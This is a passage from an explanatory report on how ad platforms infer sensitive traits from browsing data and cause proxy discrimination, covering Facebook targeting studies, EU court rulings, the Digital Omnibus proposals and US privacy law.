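| African American affinity | Black | 7.06 |
| Very liberal | Black | 6.44 |
| Interested in online games | Black | 4.91 |
| Very conservative | Black | 0.18 |
| Very conservative | White | 5.19 |
| Interested in hiking | White | 2.27 |
| Frequent traveller | Asian | 2.70 |
| Interested in vegetarianism | Asian | 2.23 |

Banning the "affinity" attribute would still leave advertisers with a political label that is almost as good a proxy. Some narrower attributes were even more skewed. Facebook estimated that 90% of the people interested in the magazine *Marie Claire* were women, and that 38.6% of those interested in myGayTrip.com were men interested in men, compared with 0.38% of all US users. Facebook also helped advertisers find less obvious proxies by suggesting related attributes. For myGayTrip.com, it suggested the actor Matt Dallas, whose audience contained 51 times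 the usual share of men interested in men.

An advertiser could also target people without selecting any attribute, by uploading a list of names, addresses or phone numbers. The researchers built lists of 10,000 voters who shared a trait, and Facebook could match between 57% and 71% of each list to active users. Facebook's data confirmed that 91.4% of the users matched from the list of women were women. More than 40 US states publish criminal records online, so the same method could single out people with convictions. The researchers measured these audiences but did not show them any ads.

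The third option was a lookalike audience, which let an advertiser expand a list of 10,000 people into an audience of about 4.2 million. When everyone on the list belonged to one ethnic group, the larger audience favoured that group by more than the 1.25 limit in every case except the closest match to a list of white voters.

### Skewed delivery to an audience that includes everyone

All three methods require the advertiser to choose whom to reach. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the advertiser makes no such choice. They spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads, gave competing ads identical audiences, and recorded who saw each one.

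In Facebook's ad auction, a lower bid can win if the platform predicts that the ad will be more relevant to the user, so the selection works much as it does in the mechanics' example.

The content of an ad had a large effect. Ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was more than 80% men, and ads about cosmetics one that was more than 90% women. When the researchers optimised for clicks, the same thing happened with job ads:

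| Job advertised | Most skewed audience |
| --- | --- |
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Housing ads with the same targeting and budget also reached different audiences. Some audiences were more than 72% Black, and others were about 51% Black.

The researchers tested whether Facebook showed an ad to more men only because men had begun to click on it. They made the pictures in some ads more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still held a stereotypically male or female image. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the image. Viewers could not have caused this, so Facebook's software must have classified the picture and predicted who would like it.

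An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% men on a very low budget and less than 45% men on a high one. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses those auctions. Predictions about who would be interested in the ad don't explain the difference.

The researchers ran only a small set of job and housing ads and did not claim that all such ads are as skewed as these. But their study was the first to show the effect on a real platform. Facebook had told the US housing department, which was suing it, that there was "no evidence" of the effect.

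### "Ethnic affinity" and what replaced it

Facebook's best-known proxy for race was its own "ethnic affinity" category. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that they could buy housing ads that excluded users with a particular affinity, such as African American. Facebook replied that the category measured users' interest in content related to an ethnic community, based on the pages and posts they engaged with, and did not record their race.

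The company nevertheless agreed in 2017 to bar the category from ads for housing, jobs and financial services, and renamed it "multicultural affinity". Half a year later, reporters found that Facebook was still accepting discriminatory housing ads. In 2019 it settled with US civil-rights groups and removed age, gender and some location targeting options from ads for housing, jobs and credit, which it classed as "special ad categories". It dropped the affinity categories altogether in 2020.

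In January 2022, Meta removed sensitive interests from its targeting menu for all ads, not just those in the special categories. The removed interests included "Catholic Church" and "same-sex marriage", which Speicher and colleagues had listed four years earlier.

These changes limited what advertisers could select, but the platform still predicted who would click. In June 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department housing-discrimination case that addressed those predictions. Meta agreed to stop offering the restricted lookalike tool, which Sapiezynski and colleagues had shown to be nearly as skewed as the ordinary one. It also agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ in sex or estimated ethnicity. Meta does not ask US users for their ethnicity, so correcting unequal delivery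 requires inferring it from information such as surnames and postcodes. Court oversight of the agreement was due to end in June 2026.

That system was built for the United States. *Profiling by Proxy* (Dent, 2025), a report for the UK campaign organisation Open Rights Group, collects tests from other countries in which researchers advertised real vacancies without targeting men or women. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch's ad for truck drivers in Germany reached more than 4,500 men and fewer than 400 women, while its ad for childcare workers reached nearly 6,500 women and about 250 men. In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in the UK. Its ad for mechanics reached an audience that was 96% men, and its ad for nursery nurses reached one that was 95% women. The group found similar patterns in France and the Netherlands in 2023, after Meta had removed the sensitive options, and filed complaints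 in both countries. The Dutch human-rights institute upheld its complaint in February 2025, and France's equality watchdog reached a similar conclusion later that year, though neither body can impose a penalty.

Dent also found that an advertiser in a special ad category could still target people by language, which can be a proxy for ethnicity or national origin, and by several interests that suggest a low income. She concludes that proxies make legal bans on discrimination "essentially useless", but her evidence doesn't go that far. An advertiser can no longer exclude Black users from a housing ad by ticking a box, as anyone could in 2016. Most of the tests she describes concern gender, predate 2022, and used an option that told Facebook to find people likely to click. They are good evidence that ad delivery remains skewed after targeting options are removed, but they don't measure how often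 advertisers exploit proxies on purpose.

### Discrimination by association

Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, argues in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2019) that discrimination law should cover such cases whether or not the platform has guessed correctly. She calls the practice affinity profiling, which means grouping people by their assumed interests instead of only by their personal traits.

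*Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2019) reports her example of a company that withholds a job ad from readers of *Cosmopolitan*. Most of the magazine's readers are women, so most of the people who miss the ad are too, even though the company can say that it has nothing against women and has not recorded anyone's sex.

Wachter's answer is a concept from existing European law, discrimination by association. It applies when someone is treated significantly worse because of a connection to a protected group, and she would count an assumed gender or an affinity as such a connection. The person does not have to belong to the group. This has three consequences:

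- A company could not defend itself by saying that it had inferred only an interest.
- People whom it misclassified could bring a claim. In the mechanics' example, these would include the 15 men who read only the fashion site and miss the ad because they look like women to the model.
- People whom it classified correctly could bring a claim without disclosing their religion or sexual orientation to a court.

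The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted something close to this in a case that involved no computers. An electricity company suspected tampering in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, so it hung its meters there six or seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. Elsewhere it put them at about head height. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district, complained. She was not Roma, but the company's use of address as a proxy affected her too, and the Court ruled in 2015 that the ban on ethnic discrimination also protected her.

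### Is an interest a trait?

Platforms can answer that liking gospel music does not make anyone Black, which is right as far as any one person is concerned. Facebook's categories were also quite inaccurate for some groups. When Speicher and colleagues uploaded lists of voters by race, the corresponding affinity category covered 82.5% of the Black voters Facebook could find, but only 50.8% of the Hispanic voters and 28.8% of the Asian voters.

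The defence fails for the group as a whole, because excluding everyone with a label that covers four-fifths of Black users excludes most Black users, whatever the label is called. In a related setting, Advocate General Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, doubted that it was relevant, or always possible, to distinguish people who are merely interested in a sensitive subject from people who belong to the group concerned, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

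A harder objection is that nearly every interest is more common in some protected group. White users in North Carolina were more than twice as likely as others to be interested in hiking, so a rule against every skewed audience would stop a boot shop from advertising to hikers. Under European law, a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage is lawful if it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. That test would easily allow the boot shop's advertising, but it would not allow a landlord to advertise flats only to hikers. The objection is therefore strong against applying Wachter's idea to all advertising, but much weaker against applying it to jobs, housing and credit.

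Advertisers can also say that a skewed audience reflects what people want. If fewer women click on ads for mechanics' jobs, showing those ads to more women raises the cost of each applicant. But men and women who are equally interested still have unequal chances of seeing the ad. In the example, 50 of the men and 10 of the women would have clicked, and the ad reaches, on average, 63% of those men and 3% of those women. The platform can't identify the ten women because nothing in their histories sets them apart from other women, so it estimates each one's interest as the average for people with similar histories.

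Wachter concedes that proof is a problem. People don't know which ads they have not seen, and they cannot tell whether others saw them without data from the platform. She adds that algorithms create new groups that no discrimination law protects, such as people who share a set of browsing habits. Someone who loses an offer because they own a dog has no claim unless dog ownership correlates with a protected trait.

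### What the EU's Court of Justice has decided

Discrimination law applies when someone is treated worse, while the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies earlier, when a company collects or uses personal data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and some biometric data, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list age, gender or income, although systems infer age and gender more accurately than most other traits.

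Two rulings decided how broadly to interpret the word "reveal". One of them, C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that people who received public funds had to declare their interests, including information about their "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and that the authorities published the declarations online. One person was sanctioned for not filing a declaration and challenged the law.

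The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but a partner's name usually reveals it. In August 2022 the Court ruled that publishing data liable to indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*, the Court also objected to publishing every transaction above €3,000, because together the entries would let any internet user build a detailed picture of someone's private life.

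The second ruling, C-252/21, *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt*, dealt directly with browsing. Germany's competition authority had ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook accounts with data about people's visits to other sites and apps. In July 2023 the Court ruled on several points:

- Visits to some sites can reveal sensitive facts even if the user types nothing. The examples that Lewis Silkin's *The end of consent-less tracking by online platforms in the EU?* quotes are flirting apps, gay dating sites, and the websites of political parties and health services.
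- The protection applies whatever the company's purpose and whether or not the information is correct, according to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*. A journalist who reads a party's website for work is covered as much as a member.
- It also applies, as the law firm activeMind.legal points out, if the data reveal something about a person other than the user.
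- Visiting a site does not make the visit public. Even clicking a "Like" or "Share" button does so only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to make such data public, as a summary from the EU's human-rights agency, FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, explains.

The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether Meta's data had in fact revealed anything sensitive.

Neither ruling sets a threshold for how probable an inference must be before the data counts as sensitive. A partner's name reveals sexual orientation almost with certainty, while a search for compression socks only slightly raises the chance that someone is pregnant. Counting any change in probability would make almost every history sensitive, but requiring near-certainty would exclude most of the inferences in this field. A later case (C-21/23, 2024) points towards the broader reading, because the Court treated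 online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

Critics think this broad reading of the GDPR goes too far. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the authorities have interpreted the regulation into a "law of everything". In practice, the broad reading often means that a company must ask for explicit consent rather than stop, and many people agree to whatever a banner proposes.

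### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The rules may soon change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* describes as an effort to improve competitiveness and simplify regulation. A draft leaked shortly before would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing the ruling in the Lithuanian case, but the Commission left this limit out of its official proposal.

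It did propose to narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record would count as personal only for a company able to identify the person. Advertising firms often store browsing histories under random identifiers instead of names, so they could have argued that their inferences were not personal data.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, removed most of this. By March 2026 a Council draft had dropped the new definition and a change to the rules on automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed both removals. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and allows the use of sensitive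 data for training AI models, with new safeguards. The position also lists cases in which websites would no longer need consent for cookies, including measuring their audience.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. The privacy group noyb reads this as allowing almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI", including chats and posts from decades ago. This is an opponent's reading, and the text does keep the right to object. But noyb is correct that people can make little use of that right if they do not know that a company holds their data.

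As of early December 2026, none of this is law, so the Court's two rulings still apply in full. Two European Parliament committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, and noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. It can't begin negotiating with the Council until then.

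### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission instead brings cases against companies whose practices it considers unfair or deceptive, and its order against Avast is the most relevant to browsing histories. Avast makes antivirus software and browser extensions, which it promoted as protection against tracking. From 2014 to 2020, its subsidiary Jumpshot sold more than 100 companies the browsing records that these products collected.

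Avast said it had removed identifying information, but the records carried a unique identifier for each browser that let buyers follow one person over time. In its complaint, the FTC stressed how much the visits revealed about people's health concerns, religious beliefs and political leanings, and quoted records of visits to a paper on breast cancer symptoms and to a French dating site. The order, which became final in June 2024, required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. Avast also had to delete the data Jumpshot had received and any products or algorithms Jumpshot had derived from it.

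That last requirement is unusual, because deleting raw data normally leaves everything learned from them intact. But the order binds only Avast. The case was based on Avast selling detailed records without proper notice or consent, so it does not stop a company that has consent from inferring a customer's religion.

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose such inferences to a person who asks, including those it generated itself and those it drew from public records. The company does not have to reveal a formula that is a trade secret.

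Colorado's privacy rules go further for sensitive traits. They generally require consent before a company uses personal data to infer someone's religion, health or sexual orientation, and they treat browsing data used this way as sensitive.

Federal protection against proxy discrimination has weakened. US courts have long allowed some claims against practices that look neutral but have unequal results. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. People can still sue under the housing and employment statutes, but they must gather the evidence themselves.

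### Access, correction and other people's data

On paper, people in the EU and California have similar rights over what a company has inferred about them:

| | EU | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See an inference | Yes | Yes, but not trade secrets behind it |
| Correct a wrong one | Yes | Yes |
| Delete it | In some circumstances | Usually only data collected from the person |
| Use these rights for household data | Yes, if the data relate to the person and a copy would not harm others | No |

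Access requests are useful only if the company holds the inference in a form that people can read. An advertising system may store a person as 2,048 numbers, none of them labelled "religion". The company could hand over the numbers and truthfully say it has no record of the person's faith, even though a classifier could quickly infer it from them. Access requests can still be valuable where companies keep plainer records. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, notes that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights at work. Turki also cites a study by the European Trade Union Institute, according to which the Digital Omnibus is expected to weaken employees' data rights.

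Correction is harder, because it can be unclear whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose a company records a 70% chance that a woman is a parent, and 70% of people with similar histories are. She has no children, but the company can say that its estimate was accurate. To dispute an inferred religion or illness, a person may also have to disclose the truth, which the privacy rules were meant to let them keep private.

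A correction may not last either, because the signals that produced the inference are still there. Dent describes a Facebook user who was distressed by health and parenting ads and used the platform's controls to opt out of them. The ads decreased at first and then increased again, and Facebook added new health and parenting interests to her profile without telling her.

Deletion rights have a similar gap. California's general right covers data that a company collected from the person, so on the usual reading a woman could have her searches for pregnancy vitamins deleted while the company kept its inference that she was pregnant. The state's Delete Act is broader but applies only to data brokers. Since August 2026, brokers have had to act on deletion requests made through a single state website, and these requests cover all the personal information a broker holds about someone unless an exception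 applies.

In the UK and the EU, people can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and companies cannot refuse. Meta disputes that this right covers its targeted ads. It settled a case brought by the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll and stopped using her data for those ads in March 2025. According to Dent, thousands of people in the UK later made the same request, but Meta had not given them a way to opt out.

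The largest gap concerns data about other people. The Court of Justice protects information that reveals something sensitive about someone other than the user, but the practical rights are designed for records that belong to one person. If Sara's searches lead a company to label her whole household as expecting a baby, her lodger may want the label removed, but Sara may not want him to see it. EU law requires the company to weigh their interests against each other. California avoids the problem by excluding household data from the rights of access, correction and deletion.

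Consent has the same limit, because someone who uploads a contact list agrees only for themselves. A friend on that list cannot have the platform delete what it has learned from everyone else. A general pattern, such as the higher click rate of people who read only the football site, is not information about any identifiable person, so none of the 1,000 users in the example has a right to see it or have it corrected.
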